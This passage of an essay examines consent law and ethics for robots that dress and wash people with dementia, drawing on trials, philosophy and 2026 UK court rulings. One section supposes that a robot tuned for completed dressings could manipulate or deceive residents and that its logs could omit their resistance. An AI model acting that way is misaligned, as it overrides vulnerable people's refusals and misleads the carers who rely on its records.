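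Later results are less encouraging. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 patients in Düsseldorf to hear about a dementia drug with or without visual aids. The aids were brain scans, a diagram of the drug's effect, and the medicine in its box. The 14 patients who saw them averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, against 5.27 for the 16 who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and so small a trial could easily have missed a real benefit. All the patients in an earlier pilot had rated the aids as helpful, so patients' ratings may not show whether support improves understanding.

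The researchers suspect that the scans and the diagram were distracting or too hard to follow. The earlier findings they review are also mixed. In one trial, patients understood a slideshow no better than an improved consent form, although repeating the explanation aloud was associated with higher scores. In another study, illustrations confused older people. A robot offering someone a cardigan might therefore do better to hold it up and repeat the explanation than to play an animation. Simple pictures may still help with everyday choices. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) cites a study in which people with dementia found Talking Mats, a set of picture symbols, useful for decisions about their daily lives.

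*Project DECIDE, part II* (2023), the plan for a German trial, reports that research so far has improved understanding but not overall capacity to consent. The team thinks earlier researchers worked on the wrong thing. People with Alzheimer's struggle with the content of a conversation but often keep their feel for the relationship, so the team proposed to interview 80 people both at home and in a clinic to see whether familiar surroundings helped them decide. If the team is right, a robot has the advantage of working in the user's own bedroom, but the large disadvantage that the user may have no relationship with it.

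None of these trials involved touch, undressing or a robot. The Düsseldorf trial admitted only people with early-stage Alzheimer's and excluded those with other dementias, so it provides little evidence about someone whose abilities change within the hour.

### When what she values and what she wants now disagree

The psychiatrist George Szmukler has argued that a person's will and her preferences are different things. He uses "will" to mean her settled values and commitments, and "preference" to mean what she feels like at the moment. The two usually agree. But suppose the woman of 78 has dressed carefully all her life and has often told her daughter that she would hate visitors to find her in a nightdress. This morning, with visitors due at eleven, she grips the nightdress and tells everyone to leave her alone. Nobody can follow both her will and her preference, so somebody has to choose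 between them. Szmukler would usually give priority to the will.

Advocates of support can reply that many of these conflicts disappear once someone looks into them. She may be gripping the nightdress because the room is cold, or because the robot started with the buttons. A dressing gown might satisfy her on both counts. Where the conflict is real, they can say that choosing between her will and her preference still means interpreting her, since the interpreter can ask which of the two is more truly hers rather than what would be good for her.

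The reply shows that the choice need not turn on her welfare, but somebody may still be choosing for her. If she says no to being dressed and her daughter concludes that she really wants it, the mother could fairly complain that her daughter has replaced her. The daughter may also be the main witness to her mother's will, and may herself want the visitors to find her mother dressed. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, observes that the Committee wrote its guidance in very general terms and did not fully develop its claims. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, argues for giving will and preferences more weight in English law and for more support, but rejects the idea that the law can or should abolish all substitute decisions. Donnelly's position seems more defensible for intimate care, because on some mornings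 somebody will have to decide for the person, and it is better to regulate that openly as a substitute decision than to call it interpretation.

A robot would be a particularly poor interpreter of her will. Its records might show that she accepted the cardigan on 41 of the last 50 mornings, but a count of her preferences does not reveal what she values. She might have accepted it each time because she was cold, or because the robot was already holding it. If she refuses on the fifty-first morning, the count is a reason to ask what is different today, and perhaps to fetch someone who knows her, but it is not evidence that her real answer is yes.

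### A supporter whose task needs a yes

When a robot offers a resident a cardigan, explains the choice and interprets her answer, there is a conflict of interest, because the robot cannot finish its task until she agrees. Irish law guards against a similar conflict among people. A care home's owner, and anyone who works for the owner, cannot be a resident's decision-making assistant, co-decision-maker or court-appointed representative unless they are close family. A robot could not hold any of these posts, because the law reserves them for adults. But a robot that belongs to the home would do much of an assistant's work, so the reasons for excluding staff seem to apply to it too.

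Human carers face the same conflict every day. ARIIA reports that staff may interpret consent according to what they feel is best for the resident, may not check it again even when they doubt that she understood, and can mistake her acceptance of treatment for capacity. They also lack time to wait for an answer or to find an alternative when she refuses. A robot could do better because it doesn't work in shifts and can wait ten minutes for an answer, unless the home has only one robot for eight residents who all need it at breakfast.

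If a robot's makers measure success by completed dressings and tune the software to get more of them, they will tend to keep whatever pauses, phrases and repetitions produce a yes, whether or not more people are truly agreeing. This can happen without the makers intending it. A pushy software update also affects every user at once, far more people than a pushy carer affects on her own shift. The Committee recognises undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation in how a supporter deals with the person. A robot that told a resident her daughter would be disappointed would come close to manipulation, and one that let her go on believing its arm was her husband's would be deceiving her.

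One remedy is to have one system ask for consent and another do the dressing. AIREC's safety specialists already wanted a separate system for assessing the person, and the conflict of interest is a further reason to have one. The makers could score the asking system on how often people say yes and then pull an arm away a minute later, and leave completed dressings out of the score. A refusal should not lower the home's performance figures. The woman could also let someone she chooses from outside the home check the robot's records from time to time, and that person should be worried if nobody ever refuses the robot.

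## The view that present assent and dissent should govern

On a confused morning, the 78-year-old woman may be unable to make a decision even with her daughter's help, but she can usually still push her hand into a sleeve or pull it away. Some ethicists and dementia nurses think carers should act on that response. In the strongest version of this view, her response decides whether the dressing goes ahead, regardless of her capacity. In a weaker version, her objection still stops the dressing, but her assent is enough only if someone else has also authorised it.

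The argument for this view begins with what it is like to be handled. Undressing someone who is struggling frightens and humiliates her whether or not she could pass a capacity test. It may be worse for a person who has lost capacity, because she cannot tell herself that it will be over in five minutes. No one expects a capable person to give reasons for resisting. If he jerks his arm out of a sleeve, the carer stops first and finds out why afterwards. It seems odd that a woman should lose the power to make someone let go of her arm because she can no longer weigh up information.

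Under this view, as under supported decision-making, the robot also doesn't have to detect when her legal position changes. It only has to detect what she does, though that may be hard. Most of its mistakes on the cautious side would do little harm. For example, if she eases a stiff shoulder and the robot stops because it mistakes the movement for refusal, she loses a minute.

### How much understanding assent needs

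Most of the practice of using assent and dissent comes from research with participants who cannot consent. American federal rules define assent for children as affirmative agreement, so a mere failure to object does not count. They have no matching definition for adults with dementia. To try to fill this gap, Black, Rabins and colleagues interviewed experts on dementia research and its ethics, rather than people with dementia, for *Seeking assent and respecting dissent in dementia research* (2010). In the resulting account, assent requires at least a minimal understanding of what is going on and the ability to indicate a meaningful choice. Dissent is broader and can be verbal, behavioural or emotional.

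When a robot helps a user put on a cardigan, minimal understanding might only require her to grasp that the thing beside the bed is about to put clothes on her. She need not remember this afterwards or be able to compare it with waiting for a carer. This is far less than the four abilities a capacity test requires, but if she lifts her arm because she thinks she is hailing a bus, she has not assented to being dressed.

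Dissent needs even less understanding than assent, because a person must have some idea of what she is agreeing to but can object to what is happening to her without knowing what it is. Someone who cries out when a robot's gripper closes on her wrist has objected, even if she doesn't know what a robot is.

Assent does not replace someone else's permission in medicine or research. When an American patient lacks capacity, a surrogate usually decides, and clinicians also seek the patient's assent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act lets researchers include a person who cannot consent only if an approved ethics body has accepted the project and the researchers have consulted someone who cares for her, or another suitable person, about what she would want. During the study, they may not do anything she appears to object to unless it is meant to protect her from harm or to reduce pain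 or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the project, they must withdraw her without delay.

The same Act contains no such rule for ordinary care, where her objection is one of the things a carer considers in judging her best interests. If she pulls away from a dressing robot while a university is testing it in her bedroom, the session should normally end. If the care home then buys the robot, the same movement is only one factor for a carer to weigh. Although the law treats the cases differently because she needs to be dressed and does not need to take part in research, it is difficult to see why her resistance should matter more to a researcher than to the people who dress her every day.

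### Process consent, step by step

Jan Dewing, a nurse and researcher, set out the best-known method for working with assent in *Participatory research: a method for process consent with persons who have dementia* (2007). Dewing thought that relying on capacity tests excluded people who could still show what they wanted, and that consent given once at the start was a poor guide to what they wanted later. She wrote her five-part method for researchers, but a care home could use it with few changes for a robot that helps residents dress.

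The first part is preparation, in which the researcher gets permission to approach the person from whoever controls access to her, such as a ward manager or a relative. Dewing notes that this permission is not consent on the person's behalf. The researcher also learns about her life and about how she looks when she is at ease and when she is not. With the woman of 78, someone would learn at this stage that she hums when she is contented and goes very quiet when she is afraid.

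Next, the researcher establishes a basis for consent by finding out how the person usually agrees to and refuses things. She may accept tea by reaching for the cup and refuse it by looking at the window. The researcher also considers whether the person might still have capacity for this decision, in which case ordinary consent applies.

The researcher asks for her consent only after this, at a good time and with whatever helps her understand, such as photographs or the objects involved. This initial consent covers only that occasion, so the researcher has to seek it again at the next one, even if she seemed delighted the day before.

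The fourth part is continuous monitoring. Throughout the visit, the researcher watches for the signs identified earlier and may ask a member of staff who knows the person well whether they read those signs the same way. A dressing robot would have to do this for each garment, and arguably while putting it on, since she might be happy with a cardigan until it reaches her shoulder.

The last part is feedback and support. The researcher tells staff about anything that affected the person's well-being, as far as the person is willing, and helps her settle back into what she was doing. Robot designers could easily forget this step because the task looks complete once the person is dressed. But a woman may want company after being dressed by a robot for ten minutes, and if she was distressed, someone needs to know before the next morning.

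Process consent is a thoughtful method, but Dewing describes it without testing it, so her paper gives no figure for how often researchers read the signs correctly. The method also depends on a person who has got to know the participant, so a robot could follow all five steps and still miss a sign such as humming.

### Preferences that count for their own sake

There are two familiar reasons to give weight to the preferences of someone who lacks capacity. They are evidence of her welfare, because people are generally better off when they get what they like, and they are evidence of what she would have chosen if she could still decide. Wasserman and Navin, in *Capacity for Preferences* (2018), accept both reasons and add a third. They argue that patients who cannot make decisions can still have preferences, and that respect for persons and for their liberty gives others a reason to honour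 those preferences, even if doing so makes no difference to the patients' welfare and the preferences are not evidence of what their former selves would have chosen.

The woman might reach for the green cardigan even though the blue one is just as warm and she has never cared about colours. If preferences mattered only as evidence, a carer could put her in the blue one without wronging her. Most people would think the carer had been high-handed, which suggests that her wanting the green one matters in itself.

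Wasserman and Navin treat such preferences as a further source of guidance alongside the surrogate's judgement, not as always decisive, so their argument supports the weaker version of the view. If the delirious woman wants to stay in the wet bed, somebody still has to weigh her preference against the damage to her skin. Philosophers also disagree about what to do when present preferences conflict with what a person valued before her illness, and Ronald Dworkin thought the earlier values should usually prevail.

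In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (2022), Navin, Brummett and Wasserman went further and argued that some of these refusals are authoritative. On their account, a patient who cannot compare the treatments on offer can still have capacity to refuse them all if she has an overriding objection to a burden that every one of them involves. For example, a woman who cannot bear to have anyone touch her chest may understand enough about a bed bath to refuse it. The argument fits intimate care better than surgery, because much of the burden of being washed is obvious to the person being washed. It is weaker when her objection rests on a mistake, like the delirious patient's belief that the carer means to drown her.

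Critics doubt that assent is a coherent idea. If a person understands enough to authorise something, she can consent, and if she does not, it is unclear what her agreement adds. Baines made this case against seeking assent from children in *Assent for children's participation in research is incoherent and wrong* (2011). With adults, the worry is that saying "she assented" makes a decision taken by a woman's daughter or care home sound like her own.

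Smajdor's *Reification and assent in research involving those who lack capacity* (2022) gives a different reason for seeking assent. Drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth, Smajdor argues that people need others to recognise them as fellow human beings, whatever their cognitive ability. To ignore this need is to reify someone, or treat her as a thing. Asking for her assent responds to the need even when her answer could never amount to consent. This account avoids the criticism because it no longer treats assent as a lesser form of consent. Its drawback is that a carer could recognise her fully, hear her refuse, and wash her anyway.

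If asking matters because one human being acknowledges another, a robot's recorded "May I help with your sleeve?" may be worth nothing, and a care home might use it as a substitute for having a person ask. The question probably still does some good by giving the user a chance to refuse, but only if the robot stops when she refuses.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, in a case about confinement, the UK Supreme Court gave much more legal weight to the expressed feelings of people without capacity. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that deprives someone of liberty must follow a legal procedure and let that person challenge the deprivation in court. A deprivation of liberty has an objective element, confinement to a restricted space for a material length of time, and a subjective element, the lack of valid consent.

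In *Cheshire West* in 2014, the Supreme Court adopted what it called an acid test, by which a person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lawyers generally also took the ruling to mean that someone who lacked capacity to decide where to live could not validly consent to being confined there. A care-home resident with dementia who was happy behind a locked front door was therefore deprived of her liberty and entitled to the legal safeguards for people in that position.

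Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise an official code of practice so that people without capacity could validly consent by expressing their current wishes and feelings, provided these went beyond mere acquiescence. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the UK Supreme Court whether this would breach Article 5. Seven justices held unanimously that it would not, and overruled *Cheshire West*, according to the court's own summary of the case, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

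They found six errors in the 2014 majority's decision. The acid test was not enough by itself, because the European court looks at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. The majority had wrongly dismissed the person's lack of objection, the normality of the setting, the limits that the person's own condition imposes, and the purpose of the restrictions. It had also equated a lack of legal capacity with a lack of valid consent.

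Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, set out what the court now requires for consent. The person must be conscious of her surroundings, understand her living circumstances well enough at a basic level to express a view about them, and show that she accepts them. Her attitude then usually decides the matter, and an objection counts as much as acceptance. Consent can be tacit if she understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object but does not. Compliance by itself may not be enough, and it counts for less if she is on sedatives that could suppress an objection. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude.

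The justices applied this standard to two of the people in the 2014 case, known as MIG and MEG. They concluded that MIG, who was happy in a family-style placement, had validly consented. They reached the same conclusion about MEG, who lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillisers, had outbursts, and was sometimes physically restrained. MEG's case shows how much the standard leaves to interpretation. The court considered that the drugs had not stopped her forming a view and that the outbursts did not undermine her consent, but a robot designed to disregard outbursts from someone generally contented would be ignoring dissent.

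### Why the ruling does not authorise touch

The ruling concerns deprivation of liberty and creates no new form of consent to being touched. A woman can be content to live in a care home but furious about being washed there. If she lacks capacity to decide about the wash, whoever washes her must still rely on section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) tells organisations in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* that their duties under the Act and at common law continue as before.

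Extending this reasoning from contentment with a home to assent to a sleeve would also be risky. Contentment with a home is a settled attitude that staff can observe over months, and the Department suggests that assessing it may take several visits. Assent to having a sleeve put on concerns one act, lasts perhaps thirty seconds, and can end while the sleeve is only halfway up the arm.

Under the new law, a resident's reaction to being touched can still count as evidence of whether she objects to her confinement. The Department lists refusing care and pushing staff away during care among the signs that a person may be objecting. If a person fluctuates between seeming content and seeming to object, it tells care providers to refer her to the local authority or the court. So if a robot's log shows that a resident pulled away on 11 mornings out of 30, that may bear on whether she is lawfully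 living in the home, and the home should read the log promptly.

### The charities' objection

Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, intervened in the case and lost. They called the outcome "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. In court they had urged particular care because the judges were not considering any actual person's circumstances. They also argued that where the European court had accepted consent from people without legal capacity, those people had lost that capacity in general, for example through guardianship, and nobody had found them unable to decide about the particular care arrangements in question.

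Part of the justices' answer, quoted by Kelly and colleagues, was that ignoring everyone's views because some people cannot express any would set an arbitrary threshold and could lead to unnecessary interference in the lives of those who can. The justices understood the wish to guarantee residents regular reviews and an independent person on their side, but did not think it a good reason to stretch the meaning of deprivation of liberty.

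Both sides have a case, but the charities have identified a real difficulty with letting present assent govern. When staff decide that a resident is content, she may lose the outside checks that could have shown they were wrong. Wells (2026) makes a constitutional version of this complaint in *The Discipline of Reasons*, arguing that the court may have permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention without law. There are also early signs of practical trouble. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (2026) quotes a barrister for one vulnerable person telling the court that councils had begun trying to end cases in inappropriate circumstances.

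The history of *Cheshire West* gives reason to worry that records will omit dissent. P, the third person in that case, wore incontinence pads and sometimes tried to remove them. After a hearing, staff at his home rewrote their records to leave out that he had tried to hit them and take off a pad, and that a carer had held him to stop him. The staff had deleted the evidence of P's dissent to intimate care. One employee told the council, and those responsible lost their jobs. A robot's log would be harder to rewrite by hand, but if the manufacturer chose to record "task completed" and discard the struggle, the log would omit such dissent for every user.

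### Objections that come and go

Judges in the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who may lack capacity, have since had to apply the ruling to people who send mixed signals. One of the fullest of these judgments, Burrows's *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026), includes P's records. Burrows knew the background well from working on *Cheshire West* as a junior barrister (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *AGNI*, 2026).

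AR is a 25-year-old man with autism and a moderate to severe learning disability who communicates through signs and gestures. He lives in supported accommodation with locked doors and a member of staff beside him day and night. He enjoys swimming and adventure golf there, but he has also tried to open the garden gate and climb onto the roof, sometimes when quite calm, and has refused to unpack a suitcase he brought from his parents' house. As an example of how the routine could override small wishes, his barrister said that if he asked for food on waking, staff would encourage him to complete his personal care first.

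Burrows held that AR was not confined in the relevant sense, mainly because the restrictions were protective and AR's life was relatively normal. That settled the case, but Burrows also considered consent and did not find that AR had consented. He accepted that AR's likes and dislikes were genuine and deserved respect, but saw little evidence that AR understood the arrangements they related to. Burrows thought that a person who expresses contentment does not necessarily understand what they are content with. The woman who mistakes the robot's arm for her late husband's is in a similar position, although a camera would record only her smile and apparent willingness.

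Burrows also asked what should happen when a person's position changes from time to time, and who should decide. He could give only a general answer, that courts should err on the side of caution and provide Article 5 rights if there is serious doubt about consent. This did not help AR, who lost those rights on the other ground.

A few days later, Judge Tindal heard the case of TW, a woman in a care home who had previously been detained in a psychiatric hospital. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) quotes his attempt to place the new cases on a spectrum. People like MIG, who are happy where they live, are at one end, and people who strongly object are at the other. In between he put SM, whose objection was "occasional and changeable", and AR, who neither clearly objected nor clearly consented. TW's situation was closest to AR's, but with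 the important difference that she had objected repeatedly.

Unusually, TW also voiced her objections mainly to people from outside the home rather than to the staff who looked after her every day. An experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with her had concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. The council then took a neutral position in court because its social worker thought the assessor had incomplete information. A robot would be one of the daily carers, so it might record a month of cooperative mornings from a woman who was telling every visitor that she wanted to go home.

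Courts have had less difficulty when a person objects persistently. Judge Hilder said a woman called BW was "objecting as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do" and treated hers as a model case for safeguards, according to Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026). The phrase "as her condition enables her" is helpful because it measures an objection against what the person can manage. For some residents, a slight turn of the head may be the strongest objection they can make.

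These judgments give a robot little in the way of a rule. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026) explains that most of the new judgments depend on their own facts and do not bind other courts. They also concern attitudes that lasted for weeks or months. SM's occasional, changeable objections are the closest to those a robot might meet during a morning with someone who has Lewy body dementia. A court deciding about confinement can treat that pattern as borderline and consider the wider circumstances. A robot holding a user's sleeve has to respond to each objection as it happens, and on the assent view it should stop for an occasional objection just as it would for a frequent one.

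### When she does nothing

The view's weak point is acquiescence. When a care robot offers a woman a cardigan, the view gives a clear answer if she reaches for it or pushes it away, but on many mornings she will do neither.

If the robot treats a user's stillness as assent, it will undress anyone too tired, sedated or frightened to resist. The Department of Health and Social Care warns assessors that sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and not wanting to be a burden can all affect whether people express what they want. Dementia often causes apathy, and Lewy body dementia can also make movement slow and stiff, so a user may want to pull away but be unable to do so in time.

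This can mislead a robot that looks only for resistance. To use invented figures, suppose she is willing to be dressed on 80 mornings out of 100 and unwilling on the other 20, but resists on only half of those 20. The robot stops on 10 mornings and dresses her on 90, including 10 when she is unwilling, and its records for all 90 look the same. If illness or a new sedative reduces her resistance to one unwilling morning in five, the robot will stop only 4 times and dress her against her will 16 times. It will record fewer refusals even though it is dressing her against her will more often.

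The opposite rule, under which the robot continues only if she actively shows agreement, avoids this problem but leaves passive people undressed. Someone with advanced dementia may show no sign of agreement to anything for days, and she still needs washing. Defenders of assent can reply that a person entitled to decide for her should do so. That is sensible, and research practice already works this way, but it means that present assent alone cannot govern care for the people who depend on care most.

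The Supreme Court's idea of tacit consent suggests a partial answer, because silence counts as consent only where the person had a realistic opportunity to object. A dressing robot would have to do more than pause for two seconds before the next sleeve. The user would need to know that something was about to happen, be physically able to refuse at that moment, and have some reason to believe that the robot would stop if she did. The best evidence would be that she has refused this robot before and it stopped. If she has never refused it in six months, her stillness this morning is very weak evidence that she consents.

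## The view that earlier instructions should govern

On this view, when a user cannot decide for herself, the robot should follow the instructions she gave earlier, when she could. On a morning when she is lucid, the woman of 78 could tell the robot much of what it would otherwise have to guess from her stillness. She might say that when she goes quiet she is frightened and it should stop, or that she wants dry clothes even on days when she does not know what the robot is.

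A user who leaves instructions in advance makes the decision herself, at a time when she could pass any capacity test, so nobody has to interpret her wishes later when her capacity is in doubt. She can also settle questions that others would probably get wrong, such as whether she would rather lie in a wet nightdress for an hour or have a machine change her. If she leaves no instructions, the robot will still follow someone else's, most likely the manufacturer's default settings.

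### Dworkin on critical interests

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argued that we should respect even choices that are bad for the people who make them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. He thought it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will care how others treat her if she develops dementia, so Dworkin concluded that they should follow what she decided while competent, even if she now wants the opposite. He called this precedent autonomy. It requires an actual decision that anticipated the present circumstances, so a daughter's report that her mother always dressed carefully would not be enough.

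In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added an argument about welfare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarises. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as being warm and unafraid. Critical interests concern whether what one values comes about, even if one never experiences it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and others can still serve that interest after he dies. Similarly, a woman who has never let her son see her undressed may have a critical interest in not being washed by him, even if she has stopped minding.

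The argument works well in that example because she loses almost nothing if someone else washes her. It is much less convincing if she once told the robot to dress her even if she later objected, and she is now screaming. Dworkin admitted that his position had "austere consequences". He allowed that there might be good reasons to override a patient's earlier instructions and give the life-prolonging care the patient now pleads for, but insisted that this would violate the patient's autonomy.

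Dworkin also held that earlier wishes should override present ones only when the person has lost the general ability to act from genuine preference, conviction or a sense of self. Being unable to make one complicated decision does not show that the person has lost it. The woman of 78 would probably still have this ability on many of her confused mornings.

### Replies on behalf of the present person

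The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient as she is now. Dresser also questioned whether someone profoundly changed by dementia is still the person who wrote the instruction. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

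A wash matters far less than death, but Dresser's concern for the present person applies strongly to it. The woman feels the cold gripper now, and having agreed to it in March does not help her. The argument is weaker when applied to modesty. If only present and future experience counted, her son could wash her as soon as she stopped objecting, and many people would think he had let her down.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepted much of Dworkin's framework but argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that people with dementia may still be able to form critical interests. Jaworska's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on it. As long as she can value things,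 Jaworska argues, her present values have authority, and others should help her act on them.

Jaworska's argument is a good reason to find out why someone is refusing. Suppose a woman refuses a wash because she must get tea ready for her children, who are in their fifties. She is wrong about the year, but her wish to look after them is real, and she might happily have a wash once she has laid the table. The argument helps less when a refusal expresses no value, as when someone pulls away because a flannel is cold.

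Seana Shiffrin's reply to Dworkin suits decisions about touch better than Dworkin's own view does. Shiffrin thinks that controlling one's experience through one's choices is an important part of autonomy, and that this control deserves protection for as long as a person can make choices at all. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly argues that people with dementia keep some right to present autonomy because of the sense of liberty it gives them. Defenders of Dworkin can answer that acting on one's values matters more than getting one's way. That answer is plausible for a decision about surgery, but much less so for intimate touch, such as reaching under someone's nightdress.

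Given these arguments, it seems to matter whether the earlier instruction restricts the robot or gives it permission. If a user once forbade the robot to wash her below the waist and now smiles at the idea, following her instruction protects her and she loses little. But if she once permitted the wash and is now fighting the robot off, following her instruction means forcing her.

### When the lucid person returns

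Most of this debate concerns people who will not recover, and it changes considerably when capacity fluctuates. Dworkin discussed one case of temporary incapacity, in which a Jehovah's Witness has formally refused blood transfusions but demands one after an accident leaves him deranged. Dworkin thought that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy if he would later recover and be appalled. If he were sane and found that he wanted to live, Dworkin thought his plea would count as a change of mind and doctors should respect it.

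Dresser's objections are much weaker when capacity fluctuates. A woman who may be lucid again by eleven may have to live with a decision made this morning, so even someone who considers only the future has to consider what she will think of it. It is also hard to believe that she was a different person when she lacked capacity between eight and nine.

A woman who has already had forty confused mornings is better informed than a healthy person writing a living will, because she has experienced the condition her instructions cover, although she may not remember it well. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that dementia transforms people in ways that make their new preferences legitimate, and so should reduce our confidence in earlier directives. That argument applies less strongly to her because she wrote her instructions after the confusion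 began.

In his notes, Dworkin imagined a patient who becomes lucid from time to time and wants very different, even contradictory, things each time. He denied that such a patient has autonomy "periodically", because he took autonomy to be the capacity to give structure to a continuing life. His argument would count against the woman having autonomy if she welcomed the robot on Monday and banned it on Thursday. But if she gives much the same instruction on most clear mornings, she seems to have that capacity. So it is worth asking her more than once before relying on her answer.

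Because her capacity returns, someone can also ask her at eleven whether the robot did the right thing last night, a check that an ordinary living will lacks. She might say that it was right to change her but should have turned on the light first, and the instruction can then include that step. If she does not remember, she could read a written log. Video would be more informative, but it would show her undressed and perhaps distressed, so nobody should record or replay it without her permission.

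Her approval afterwards cannot replace an instruction beforehand, because a robot that acted without one would risk doing something to her body that she later rejects. The check will also weaken as her illness progresses. If her clear mornings become rarer and then stop, nobody can ask her about the instruction she used to correct every week, and it becomes an ordinary advance directive, open to all of Dresser's objections.

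### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts, which ask professionals to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The name refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while he could hear the sirens.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a 2017 survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were ambivalent and 10% were against it. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those 463 said that illness distorts their thinking.

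Forty per cent of the opponents objected because they believed their thinking was still valid when they were unwell, and one wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Respondents on all sides had practical worries, often that a directive would go out of date.

These figures probably overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Support is higher among those who gave reasons partly because ambivalent people were much less likely to explain their answers. The respondents were mostly white British women, with an average age of 48. The survey was about psychiatric care, and it does not show what people with Lewy body dementia want from a robot that helps them wash.

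In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, asked to be admitted to hospital if she became severely manic. As her mania grew, she rejected the document and said she had been depressed when she wrote it. She was partly right, since the team had paused the drafting when her mood fell. Almost a year after her detention, she said the professionals had been right to follow the directive. She kept the self-binding part but revised other details, asking that police attend an assessment only if necessary.

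Her objection would have been very hard for a robot to evaluate. The clinicians could evaluate it because the document contained her own account of her recovery, a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity, and her description of how she behaves when she lacks capacity. Even so, only two of the at least 13 professionals who dealt with her crisis used the document to plan her treatment, whereas a robot would consult it every time.

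Jessica is only one patient. The researchers chose her because her story illustrated self-binding clearly, and she was keen to publish it. Her case also differs from daily care. She asked others to overrule her during a rare episode lasting weeks, when she could otherwise have lost a job. A dressing robot with a similar instruction might overrule someone several times a week about a choice as minor as whether to wear a cardigan.

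### Writing an instruction for a robot

"I am happy for the robot to look after me" would be nearly useless as an instruction. A user needs to say which tasks she means, because someone who welcomes help with her sleeves may hate the idea of a machine changing her incontinence pad. She also needs to say which parts of her body the robot may touch or uncover. For example, she might allow it to wash her arms, back and feet, but require that her chest stay covered throughout and that a human carer do everything between waist and knee.

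Her instructions might also cover who may be in the room. She might want her daughter there but not her son, or a particular carer whenever the robot removes her underwear, or nobody at all.

The hardest part of writing the instruction is saying what a later "no" should mean. The user could ask the robot to stop for the day, to cover her up and ask again in twenty minutes, or to fetch a person. She could give different answers for different tasks, perhaps accepting that she goes without a cardigan if she refuses it, but asking for a carer if she refuses to have wet clothes changed. The instruction should also list her own signs, including those that look like refusal but aren't. If she always swears when her bad shoulder moves, it should specify whether the robot stops or just slows down.

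In the project that Jessica joined, drafting the instructions took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and another 78 with a clinician, which is longer than some lucid periods. The woman would probably need several clear mornings, and she should try letting the robot help with her sleeve before deciding about more intimate care.

A user should date her instruction and review it, but an expiry date is dangerous. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, describes a man with motor neurone disease who refused life support on a form with a "valid until" box. A professional had filled in a date without discussing it with him. The case reached court days before that date, when he could apparently no longer communicate a new decision, and the judge found that he had never meant to set a limit. Software would have let the refusal lapse on that date, so a reminder to ask the user again is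 safer.

### What English law gives it

In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can make a legally binding advance decision to refuse a specified medical treatment. But the Legal Action Group, a legal charity and publisher, explains that this covers only treatment by someone providing health care, not personal care such as clothing and washing. The Alzheimer's Society's *Advance decisions and dementia* also says people cannot use an advance decision to refuse washing or bathing, and the charity Mind says the same about being kept clean.

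In England, an instruction about robot care would usually be an advance statement. Carers must consider such a statement when judging best interests but need not follow it, according to NHS England's *Advance Decisions to Refuse Treatment Guide* (2017). Putting it in writing gives it more weight. The instruction would have more force in Ontario, where it could bind a substitute decision-maker.

An earlier refusal of washing does not bind carers, because washing isn't treatment. That rule makes sense for "never wash me", but "never let a robot wash me" is different, because the person would still accept a wash from a human. The second refusal isn't binding either, but a care home that ignored it because the robot was cheaper would struggle to show that it had acted in the person's best interests.

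An instruction to carry on despite her refusal has even less legal support. Ruck Keene explains that even a binding advance decision cannot compel others to ignore later behaviour that contradicts it. In 2021 Mr Justice Poole held that what a person says or does after losing capacity can invalidate an advance decision, if it is clearly inconsistent with the decision remaining "fixed". He added that fluctuating adherence may well meet that test, which could make an advance decision unreliable for anyone whose views change with her illness. Another judge had earlier suggested that fleeting contrary views would not be enough to invalidate one.

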